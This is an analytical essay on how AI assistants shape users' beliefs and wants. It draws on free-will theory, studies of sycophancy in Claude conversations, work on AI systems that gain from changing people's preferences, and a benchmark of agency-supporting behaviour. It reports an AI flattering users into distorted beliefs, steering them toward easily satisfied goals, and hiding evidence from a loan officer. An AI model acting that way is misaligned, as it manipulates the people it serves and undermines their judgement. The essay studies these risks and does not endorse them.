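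By this definition, a situation can have disempowerment potential without causing harm, as when a patient relies on her doctor. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

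The study also measured dependence, on a scale from habitual checking to being unable to function without the chatbot. In the worst cases, people consulted it before nearly everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the people in conversations with moderate or severe dependence had no working support from other people. We can't tell from this whether chatbots make people dependent or whether people who are already struggling turn to them. Not every loss of skill is a problem. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. It would matter more if the loan officer could no longer judge a file, because she needs that skill to act on her own view of what is fair.

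People usually asked for the advice they got, so manipulation is the wrong word for much of this influence. They asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to someone they were dating, and accepted the answer. When a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which people had actually adopted a false belief were also rated above average, presumably because those people didn't know the belief was false. Conversations in which people had acted against their values were rated much lower, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret.

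This could create the kind of incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, because developers often train chatbots on human ratings. They usually first train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked without it, so it didn't steer Claude towards or away from such answers.

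The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

It is unclear how much the experimental effects carry over to daily use. Few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their mind. But people also use assistants for months and tell them about their lives, which no experiment here reproduced. Sharma and colleagues studied real use, but only one conversation at a time, and they couldn't know what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning consenting people to differently slanted assistants and following them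 for a year.

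## If every choice is shaped by earlier influences, whose choice is it?

A writing assistant that makes one-sided suggestions can shift people's opinions, at least for a while. So can a teacher, a parent or a newspaper, and nobody chooses the childhood that makes her open to some arguments and not others. If the software's influence makes the loan officer's refusal less her own, we need to explain why her other influences don't do the same. Philosophers usually discuss this as part of the problem of free will, and in recent decades much of the debate has been about invented cases in which someone secretly engineers another person's mind.

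Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could be free and responsible even if that were true, and incompatibilists think they couldn't. Compatibilists don't count every act as free, of course. They look for features that separate a normal decision from a compulsion, and four of their proposals come up again and again:

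- The person's desire isn't irresistible, and the act is in character.
- She identifies with the desire, meaning that she wants to be moved by it.
- She would respond to good reasons against the act.
- She is able to regulate her behaviour in the light of moral reasons.

### The manipulation argument

De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the usual argument against compatibilism in three steps:

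1. If somebody secretly engineers a person to choose as she does, she isn't responsible for the choice, even if she meets the compatibilist conditions.
2. She doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people whose choices have prior causes that settle them.
3. So if determinism is true, ordinary people aren't responsible either.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom supports the second step with a series of four cases. In each one, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions above.

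- **Case 1:** Just before Plum starts thinking about White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that this will lead him to kill her.
- **Case 2:** The neuroscientists do their work at the beginning of Plum's life, programming him so that he will reason selfishly enough to kill her decades later.
- **Case 3:** Plum's family and community drill the same selfishness into him when he is too young to resist.
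- **Case 4:** Nobody has any plans for Plum. He has an ordinary childhood in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes make him exactly as selfish as before.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in Case 1, and then asks whether any difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. Neither a delay of some decades nor replacing the neuroscientists with strict parents seems to do so. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible in any of the four cases is that his act results from causes beyond his control.

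In an older version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Critics objected that such a person isn't really reasoning, so Pereboom moved the interference to just before the reasoning starts (Moore 2024, *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*). Buckareff still objects, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, that what a directly manipulated person does isn't an exercise of his intentional agency at all. But this is less convincing for Case 2, where the neuroscientists finished their work long before Plum acted.

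In Alfred Mele's zygote case, nobody interferes with the person during his life. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of the universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who will bring the event about. She creates that egg in a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie, who thinks matters over like anyone else and does what Diana wanted. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that his egg came about in the usual way. Many people feel that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie.

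Stephen Kearns raises a dilemma for all these stories. If the engineering takes away Plum's responsibility, then he does differ from ordinary people, and the second step is false. If it doesn't, the stories should be just as convincing without it, and Kearns thinks they aren't. Mele offers a related case, in which a gentle woman named Paru wakes up with a murderer's values after psychologists have replaced her own. Her world isn't deterministic, and until the last moment she might kill one neighbour, kill another, or faint. She kills one of them and still seems to have an excuse, although nothing determined her choice. So at least part of what bothers us about Plum may be the neuroscientists and not determinism. Incompatibilists reply, for instance, that the engineering just makes it easier to see causes we normally overlook.

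### Accepting that the engineered person is responsible

Harry Frankfurt denies the first step. He argues that a person's freedom depends on how her mind is organised when she acts, and in particular on whether she identifies with the desire that moves her. If a manipulator gave her a new character, she would still be responsible for what she did with it. Frankfurt says we all owe our characters to circumstances we didn't control, and it makes no difference whether those were natural forces or another person's design. Philosophers call this a structural view, in contrast to historical views, which hold that how she came to be that way also matters.

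Another of Mele's cases is the hardest for Frankfurt. Chuck enjoys killing, and he deliberately got rid of his early qualms about cruelty. Sally is one of the gentlest people alive. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's. She wakes up surprised by her desire to kill a neighbour she never liked, checks it against her values, finds that it fits, and kills him. If responsibility depends only on her present state of mind, she is as responsible as Chuck, and very few people can believe that.

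Michael McKenna defends compatibilism more cautiously. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014), he takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. Plum in Case 4 can feel remorse, resent an insult and take pride in what he does, like an ordinary person. Someone undecided about free will shouldn't assume that Plum isn't responsible, since that is the question in dispute. Pereboom insists that nothing relevant changes between the cases, so her uncertainty about Case 4 should carry back through Case 3 to Case 1. McKenna doesn't claim to have shown that Plum is responsible in Case 1. He only needs Plum's responsibility there to be unclear, because that puts the first step of the argument in doubt.

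Pereboom agrees that we should start out undecided about Case 4, but he thinks Case 1 is a clearer example that an undecided person can learn from. McKenna grants that Case 1 carries some weight, but he sets against it the example of Ann, whose parent died slowly of cancer during her childhood. She grew up believing that life is short and that she mustn't waste it. Ann didn't choose this influence, and as a child she could hardly have resisted it, much like Plum in Case 3, but almost everyone would hold her responsible for how she lives. Pereboom admits that this counts against his view. The two largely agree about which intuitions people have, but disagree about how much weight to give them. McKenna trusts our reactions to people like Ann more than our reactions to people controlled remotely, as in Case 1. That seems reasonable, although, as Pereboom points out, people rarely think about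 causes when they judge someone like Ann.

Moore gives another argument against compatibilism. He imagines a mad scientist who controls only Plum's arm, which shoots White although Plum has no wish to kill her. Everyone agrees that Plum isn't responsible. The scientist then intervenes further and further back in the causal chain, until he is acting on Plum's brain, and Moore thinks we should go on excusing Plum. But at some point Plum starts to want White dead and to weigh up reasons for killing her. Compatibilists think this is the difference that matters, so they can refuse to treat that step like the others.

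There are also halfway positions. De Marco and Cyr report one on which people like Sally are fully responsible for what they do after the engineering but not for the character that leads them to do it. On another, they are less responsible because doing the right thing has become much harder for them.

### Looking at how the person came to be that way

On historical views, we can say that Sally has an excuse and Chuck doesn't. According to Mele, this is because the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess her values and to keep or change them. Bypassing means changing someone's values or beliefs without engaging their capacity to evaluate the change.

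Bypassing can't be enough for an excuse, though, because it happens all the time. Mele imagines Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. He gets a few urges every day, which he can resist but sometimes doesn't. A manipulator now uses subliminal messages to give him about one extra urge a day, and he gives in to roughly one in twenty of them. It would be odd to excuse Carl for eating those snacks and not the others. Mele's actual condition is therefore much narrower. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets it out, a person isn't directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

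- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed them so that the act now attracts her.
- Because of the change, she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she can do so only because of other values that she acquired in the same way.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose idea of control as responsiveness to reasons came up earlier, add a different historical requirement. The way of deciding that leads to the act must be the person's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. She normally does this as she grows up, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and accepting that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. Sally did this for her old way of deciding, but she has had no chance to do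 it for the new one.

One objection is that the psychologists could implant this attitude too, so that Sally woke up already taking responsibility for her new self. Fischer and Ravizza anticipated this and require that her view of herself rest on evidence in an appropriate way. An implanted view doesn't meet this requirement, but it is hard to say what "appropriate" means without assuming that implanting is bad, which is what they were trying to explain.

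Diana couldn't have bypassed Ernie's capacities, because he didn't have any yet, and he grew up and took responsibility for his way of deciding like anyone else. So a historical theorist who thinks that Ernie isn't responsible needs an explanation that neither account provides. Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible, though many people want the opposite verdict. His view is less strange than it sounds, since Ernie had thirty years to examine his values and Sally had one night.

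Values can also change suddenly in real life. Nomy Arpaly points out that the values of religious converts and new parents can change almost overnight, without their having planned it, and that we don't excuse them. Mele replies that such people normally have a chance to accept or reject the change, but McKenna doubts that they always do.

### Looking for a manipulator

Other philosophers think the problem in Sally's and Ernie's cases is that each was subject to someone else's will. This explanation covers both cases, while bypassing doesn't. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss several such theories and object to all of them.

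Gideon Yaffe compares two people who grow up locked in a dark room and become completely docile. One has a jailer who wants him that way, and the other ended up there through some misfortune. If the jailer's prisoner began to grow independent, the jailer would correct it, so fewer kinds of life are open to him than to the other. But if Sally's psychologists all died as soon as they had finished with her, nobody would be left to correct her, and she would have the same excuse as before.

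Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless she herself arranged for them to intend it. This explains why Ernie differs from Bernie. But it also applies to Carl when a friend tells him that he is cranky and should eat a Snickers. Waller can say that Carl's blame is reduced only a tiny amount, but her conditions don't explain why Ernie's should be reduced any more.

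Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias use causal models to identify which of the many earlier events that contribute to an act is its source. They define the source as the event that predicts the act most dependably when we vary the circumstances. Suppose Ernie has made up his mind, and then his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He might be so proud that he forgets what he was going to do. Diana would have foreseen the message and made a slightly different egg so that he still acted. Her decision therefore predicts the act better than his does, which makes her its source. Nobody designed Bernie in this way, so he is the source of his own acts.

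De Marco and Cyr reply with the case of a beginner neurosurgeon who tries to turn a sweet woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die during surgery, and one survivor develops an unrelated obsession. Because the surgeon is so unreliable, Nelida's own decision predicts the killing much better than his does, so Deery and Nahmias would have to call her the source. But she seems to have just as good an excuse as Sally.

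Natalie is a problem for nearly all these theories. She was as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her in the same way, and she too killed a neighbour. If we excuse Natalie, the manipulator wasn't essential to Sally's excuse. Some defenders of these theories accept that Natalie is responsible, but it is hard to see why she would be more responsible than Sally, since neither could have known about or resisted the change.

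### Strawson's regress

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) argues that nobody can be truly responsible for what they do, whether or not determinism is true. He reasons that when you act for a reason, what you do depends on what you are like mentally. To be truly responsible for the act, you would have to be truly responsible for being like that, so you must have consciously chosen it. But you can't choose without some preferences or values to choose by, and you would have to be truly responsible for those too, so you must have chosen them using still earlier ones. This goes back forever, and nobody has made infinitely many choices. Adding randomness doesn't help, because you aren't responsible for random events either.

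Strawson allows that people can change themselves, but he argues that their wish to change, and how well they succeed, come from what they were already like. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone justly suffers forever in hell. He doesn't expect his argument to change how choosing feels. If you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten pounds and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam, it will seem entirely up to you whether to buy the cake or give the money away, whatever you believe about the regress.

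The questionable step in Strawson's argument is the claim that being responsible for an act requires being responsible for the character behind it. Strawson supports this claim by saying that ordinary people implicitly believe it. Hartman replies, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, that ordinary people also believe the opposite. We praise someone who stops to help a beggar even if he does it because of his good upbringing, and we praise him more than a man who would have helped if he had been brought up better. We also believe that luck shouldn't affect what people deserve. These beliefs conflict, so Strawson needs a further reason to prefer the one that supports his argument. Hartman also argues that a condition nobody could meet is probably not a condition on the responsibility we thought we had.

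I think Hartman is right that the regress doesn't show that ordinary blame is a mistake. But the regress does make it hard to justify punishing people purely because they deserve to suffer. It hardly affects the case for other things the refused applicants might want, such as an explanation, a correction or compensation.

### Four loan officers

Ruth, Ines, Carol and Dora each refuse the same applicant because he has changed jobs twice in two years. He is from the neglected district and would have repaid. Each sincerely believes that people who change jobs often are bad risks, which may be true on average, and would defend this belief if asked. They differ only in how they came to hold it.

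- **Ruth** learned it from a mentor, a senior colleague who sat beside her for a year, explained his reasons and let her argue with him.
- **Ines** changed her mind over two years of working with an AI assistant. Its figures were accurate and it pointed out the exceptions. She rejected some of its other suggestions, and nobody had told it to push any particular view.
- **Carol** had an assistant that illustrated its advice with past loans but left out the borrowers who changed jobs and repaid. The vendor set it up like this because the bank renews the contract only if few borrowers default.
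- **Dora** uses a screen that shows job changes in red at the top. A programmer copied the layout from an old paper form, and nobody noticed that it made officers dwell on them.

The table applies these philosophers' theories to loan officers, whom none of them wrote about. It shows whether the influence on each woman reduces her responsibility for the refusal. For now, it leaves out what each woman knew, because philosophers debating free will usually take the knowledge condition for granted.

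| Theory | Ruth (mentor) | Ines (fair arguments) | Carol (hidden cases) | Dora (accidental framing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: only her present state of mind counts | No | No | No | No |
| McKenna: even engineered people may be responsible | No | No | No | No |
| Mele: sudden, radical bypassing excuses | No | No | No | No |
| Fischer and Ravizza: her way of deciding must be her own | No | No | No | Probably not |
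| Waller: another's effective intention reduces blame | Slightly, if the mentor wanted such refusals | No, unless the assistant has intentions | Yes | No |
| Deery and Nahmias: the act must have its source in her | No | No | Only if the vendor could steer her dependably | No |
| Pereboom: nobody deserves blame if determinism is true | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
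| Strawson: nobody is ever truly responsible | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Most of the entries are some version of "no", because the theories disagree mainly about far more extreme cases, such as Beth's in Cyr (2019), *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. Beth is a student with plenty of friends and hobbies, and a professor wants her to do nothing but study. When he fails to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. The next time she has to choose, she weighs a camping trip against studying and stays at home. Frankfurt would call this her own choice, while Mele could excuse her if the change was drastic enough. But Beth had already heard the professor's reasons and rejected them, and he succeeded only by bypassing her judgement. Ruth and Ines could have rejected the reasons they heard, and Ines did reject some.

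So if Ruth's refusal is her own, Ines's is too. It doesn't seem to matter that software supplied the arguments, at least as long as they were fair. Only Waller's theory treats the two differently. It assigns Ruth slightly less blame because her mentor wanted her to refuse such people, but it doesn't reduce Ines's blame unless we decide that her assistant has intentions of its own. It is hard to believe that two equally thoughtful officers differ in blame for this reason.

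Carol's case is harder. The free-will theories mostly give her no excuse, because she reasoned well about the cases in front of her. Her excuse is that she didn't know about the cases the vendor had removed. That excuse is strong if the assistant was her only source, but weak if she could easily have checked the bank's full loan records and had some reason to doubt the examples. Waller's discount and the ignorance excuse both reduce her responsibility, but for different reasons. If a software bug had removed the cases by accident, Waller's discount would disappear, but Carol would be just as ignorant, so I think her excuse would be the same.

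Dora is in much the same position as Carl. Something bypassed her judgement, but only mildly, and she could have resisted it. But Carl notices his urges, while Dora probably doesn't know why job changes seem so important to her. This gives her a slightly better excuse.

The table also shows a gap in Mele's condition, which requires the change to be sudden and very recent. Suppose Ines's assistant had worn down her values over two years through thousands of small nudges that never engaged her judgement, until she no longer cared whether an applicant got a fair hearing. Her values would have changed as much as Sally's, but too slowly to meet the condition. Mele presents the condition as only one way to lose responsibility, so he could add another. Frankfurt would still hold her fully responsible. None of the experiments so far has run long enough to show whether an assistant could change someone's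 values in this way.

### Does the outcome belong to whatever shaped the choice?

People sometimes argue that a system is responsible for an outcome because it shaped a person's choice, but the same reasoning would pass responsibility back to whatever shaped the system, and so on without end. Suppose Ines's lawyer argues that the assistant is responsible for Ines's refusal because it shaped her belief about job changes. By that reasoning, the vendor's engineers are responsible, because they shaped the assistant. But the engineers were shaped by their university courses, managers and competitors, which were shaped by other people and events. The lawyer can stop at the assistant or the vendor only by ignoring the principle behind her own argument.

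(Whether a machine could have an excuse because someone designed it is a separate question.)

The lawyer could extend the argument and conclude, as Strawson does, that nobody is truly responsible. That would clear Ines, but it would also clear the vendor, the bank and the man who invented the form with the red letters. So the lawyer couldn't use it to show that the assistant is more responsible than Ines.

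She could also add a condition to the argument. Responsibility might move only if whoever did the shaping knew something the other person couldn't find out, bypassed her judgement, or could keep her on course whatever she did. Any of these might make some kinds of shaping matter more than others. But then the argument depends on the added condition, and we have to check whether it holds. It holds for Carol, because the vendor knew something she couldn't see, but not for Ines.

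Someone can have a good excuse without anyone else being to blame. Mele suggests a version of the zygote case in which Diana is mad and so not responsible for anything. That doesn't make Ernie more responsible, so whatever excuse he had didn't depend on her being guilty. Likewise, whatever excuse Dora has doesn't depend on someone else being guilty. Blaming the bank for the red letters requires a separate argument, for example that it should have tested the screen on a few officers before giving it to all of them.

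The vendor is to blame for hiding cases from Carol whether or not she should have checked the records, and she can also complain that it used her. Patrick Todd has raised a related point about who is entitled to blame someone. He imagines a God who designs a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it, and then blames Ernie for the murder. Todd takes the absurdity of this as evidence against compatibilism. His critics say it is absurd because God was involved in the murder and so has no standing to complain about it. On their explanation, the applicant could still blame Carol if she had been careless, but the vendor couldn't.

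## What should an AI system serve if it helps to form what people want?

Suppose the developer builds the loan officer an assistant that tries to do whatever she wants. In January she wants to give every applicant a fair hearing, and the assistant helps her look for reasons to approve. Over the year it suggests quicker ways to work, and by December she mostly wants to get through her files, so it helps her with that. It has done what she wanted all year, but it may have helped change what she wants.

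Intent alignment means making an AI system try to do what its user, or whoever else it works for, wants. This aim is clear if the person's wants don't depend on the system, because the developer then only has to find out what they are and get the system to act on them. But if the system helps to form those wants, it can also succeed by changing them.

According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), current training methods mostly represent what a person wants with a single reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system could do, and assume that this function doesn't change.

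### How serving people's wants could reduce their agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system could understand people's intentions perfectly, never lie and never seek power, and still leave them with less control over their future. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People's intentions have causes. Upbringing, poverty, culture and politics all affect what people aim for.
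2. A capable AI system that people use a lot will become one of these causes, and they may not notice.
3. A system that maximises human approval gains from making people's goals simpler and more predictable, because such goals are easier to satisfy.
4. Agency requires a range of worthwhile goals to choose from in the future, and the ability to reach them.
5. So a system that serves people's intentions can reduce their agency.

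They support the second step with research on the feeling of being in control. According to one theory, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares this with what happens, and a match produces the feeling "I did that". The comparison helps a person notice that someone else has moved her arm, but not that someone else has given her the idea of moving it.

For the third step, they compare goals such as curing cancer with goals such as reducing inequality. A system can't change what counts as a cured patient, but it may be able to change how much inequality people will accept. They expect AI systems to influence the goals that are easiest to change.

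Their simulations are meant to show options disappearing. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that give equal reward in the long run, while random outside influences push the value she places on each one up or down. Without an AI, she goes on choosing all four. When the researchers add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates to be best for her, each recommendation makes that option slightly more valuable to her. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the random pushes largely cancel out, while 10,000 nudges in one direction add up to 50 full-sized pushes. As a result, she ends up choosing the same option nearly every time. She also gets more reward than she did without the AI, because she now values that option more, so the change would look like a success if judged by her satisfaction.

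The simulation's results mostly follow from its designers' assumptions. They assumed that recommending an option makes it more attractive and that the simulated person never gets bored. The AI just recommends the current favourite, and her choices narrow as a side effect, not because narrowing them serves its objective. The simulation is a fair illustration of a feedback loop, but it doesn't support the third step, which Mitelut and colleagues regard as a necessary result of optimisation, not just a possible one.

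An obvious objection is that any useful adviser changes what people want. A doctor who explains a scan may make a patient want an operation he had dreaded, and a good teacher may leave a pupil wanting to study a subject she had never heard of. Mitelut and colleagues accept that openness to persuasion is a useful human trait, and they don't propose to stop all influence. They want AI systems to estimate how each action would affect people's future goals and to count any loss as a separate penalty, so that a large gain in one goal can't automatically justify losing another.

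But people also lose options by making up their minds. If a careers adviser helps someone settle on nursing, law and carpentry become less attractive to her. The penalty could apply even though she has just exercised her agency. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to make these estimates, since people won't be able to predict the effects of a superhuman system's advice. A system would then judge which of her options matter, which seems at odds with protecting her control over them. They suggest starting by checking a system's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This check might catch a system that recommended censorship, but not an assistant that made a loan officer care less about fair hearings.

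### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Some theories of when a choice is a person's own would distinguish teaching from manipulation by how each changes the person's mind. Building that distinction into a training objective requires expressing it as a score, which is hard.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy videos or show him none. Bob now gives a day of videos a score of −100. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further day of them +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to how he was. Suppose a day without videos always scores 0, and the system has ten days. Whether it should show the videos depends on whether it uses Bob's current scores or the ones he would give as a conspiracy theorist.

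| Whose preference counts | Videos every day | No videos | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | −1,000 | 0 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is on each day | +800 | 0 | Shows videos |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 | Shows videos |

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are close to the second row, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Chatbots trained on human ratings are closer to the third, because people judge an answer after reading it. They may rate an answer higher because it flattered them or hid something from them.

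The first row seems right only because Bob starts out sensible. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preference would show him conspiracy videos forever. If he somehow stopped believing the theories, it would convert him back.

Serving the initial preference can even give a system an incentive to change the person. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will motivate him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry, however miserable he is.

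We can't decide which row to use from the numbers alone. If we replace the videos with piano lessons and Bob with a child who hates the first lesson and loves the rest, the table stays the same, but many parents would now choose the second or third row. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

They prove that, in one simple class of cases, a system that adds up daily scores will always have an incentive to change the person if it plans far enough ahead. In these cases the person can have two sets of preferences, and a switch from the first to the second is permanent. The result holds whenever the changed person would give a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged person ever could. In Bob's case, the total score with the videos equals the total without them after two days and is higher from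 the third day on.

Training systems to plan only a short way ahead removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others. Clickbait gets a click at once but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every such incentive.

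They then compare eight objectives, including the three in the table, and find that each one either rewards undesirable influence in some example or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. It protects Bob from the videos, but it also rules out the piano lessons, because the child as she is now would object.

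A good objective may still exist, and Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not. But the failures are worrying because they occur even though the examples assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change, which no real designer does. The model also can't directly represent a preference about being changed, and adding one might help. The child may hate her lessons and still want to become someone who plays the piano, while Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But many people never form such a preference, and a system could influence it in those who do.

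### Rewarding the outcome but not the route

Designers could avoid choosing among Bob's preferences by removing the system's incentive to change them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Under their proposal, the system still earns reward for good outcomes, but not for gains it gets by changing something delicate.

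Their toy example has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. To prevent this, the designers calculate the reward as if he were still standing there, whatever the agent does. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it will take the short way, since it doesn't have to move him to do so. (Nothing in its reward makes it help him out.)

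For Bob, the designers would score each day of videos as he would have scored it if the system had not influenced him. Every day of videos then counts as a loss of 100, so the system shows none. If a friend converted him instead, his new opinions could count, because the system had no part in the change.

The calculation uses the same kind of path-specific effect that measures how much of an outcome passes through a clinician. It requires a causal model of the person, some way to observe her preferences, and an estimate of how they would have developed without the system. When a system acts over many steps, designers can't calculate the effect from experiments alone and have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

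Removing the incentive to influence people also doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A system trained this way has no incentive to change people or to avoid changing them. It is safe only if people's preferences are fairly stable when nobody is trying to change them, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove.

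The method works worst when the system is meant to change the person. For example, a tutoring system might be rewarded when a pupil gets good marks for her coursework. Its lessons raise her marks by improving her understanding. If the designers treat her mind as delicate, the tutor gets no reward for marks raised this way. It can earn reward only in ways that bypass her mind, such as writing the coursework for her.

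Designers could treat a user's political opinions as delicate and her knowledge of algebra as open to influence. That might work for algebra, but elsewhere knowledge and wants are hard to separate. An assistant that teaches a loan officer that people who change jobs often are bad risks changes both what she believes and whom she wants to lend to. It could teach her this with fair arguments or by hiding awkward cases, and both methods affect her decisions through the same belief. Blocking or leaving open that path in the causal diagram therefore removes or keeps the reward for both methods. To reward only fair arguments, designers would have to measure whether she could assess the evidence, and the diagram doesn't show how to do that.

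Carroll and colleagues make a related criticism. If a system judges outcomes by how people's preferences would have developed without it, it gives up on helping them develop better ones, and that help may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated, so designers who use their method still have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

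### Scoring assistants on how they support agency

Developers can also look for particular behaviour that helps people run their own lives. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each one, a language model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500. Another language model graded the tested models' replies, starting from 10 and deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores of 25 models from five developers.

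| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's boyfriend or financial adviser, for example | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
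| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even at the cost of money | 42.1% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent. More capable models weren't consistently better. Four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 percent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10 percent. But on maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

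A model can't do well on all six only by obeying the user. In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the model to decide for her, giving reasons such as stress, and says she will act on its answer. The model must refuse to score highly, so these tests reward protecting her capacity to run her own life over doing what she currently wants. The tests with palindromes reward respecting what she wants over what most people would think is good for her. Both positions are reasonable, but they come from Sturgeon and colleagues' view of what agency requires. Someone who wants an AI companion after thinking carefully about it could fairly say that a refusal reduces her agency.

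People don't agree much on these judgements either. When 468 online workers rated 900 of the replies, the agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the language model used for grading and the average worker was higher, at 0.58, which makes the model a reasonable stand-in for a crowd but doesn't show that the crowd is right.

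The benchmark also evaluates one reply at a time, so a system that gradually turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist over many conversations might pass every test. Sturgeon and colleagues say later work should cover longer interactions, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. They also suggest randomised trials, which could show, for example, whether students learn more from a tutor that scores well on encouraging learning.

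### Gradual disempowerment

Even if every assistant supported its own user, people together could still lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
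2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces the human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
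6. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Their clearest case is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers and companies have less reason to serve them. Likewise, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think.

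Competition could push a bank in this direction even if nobody there wanted it. A bank that pays officers to read every file has higher costs than one that doesn't, so it may lose customers until it stops. Each customer who picks the cheaper loan gets what he wants, and so does each manager who asks an AI system to cut costs. Once banks expect to automate the job, they also have less reason to train new loan officers, which makes automation harder to avoid.

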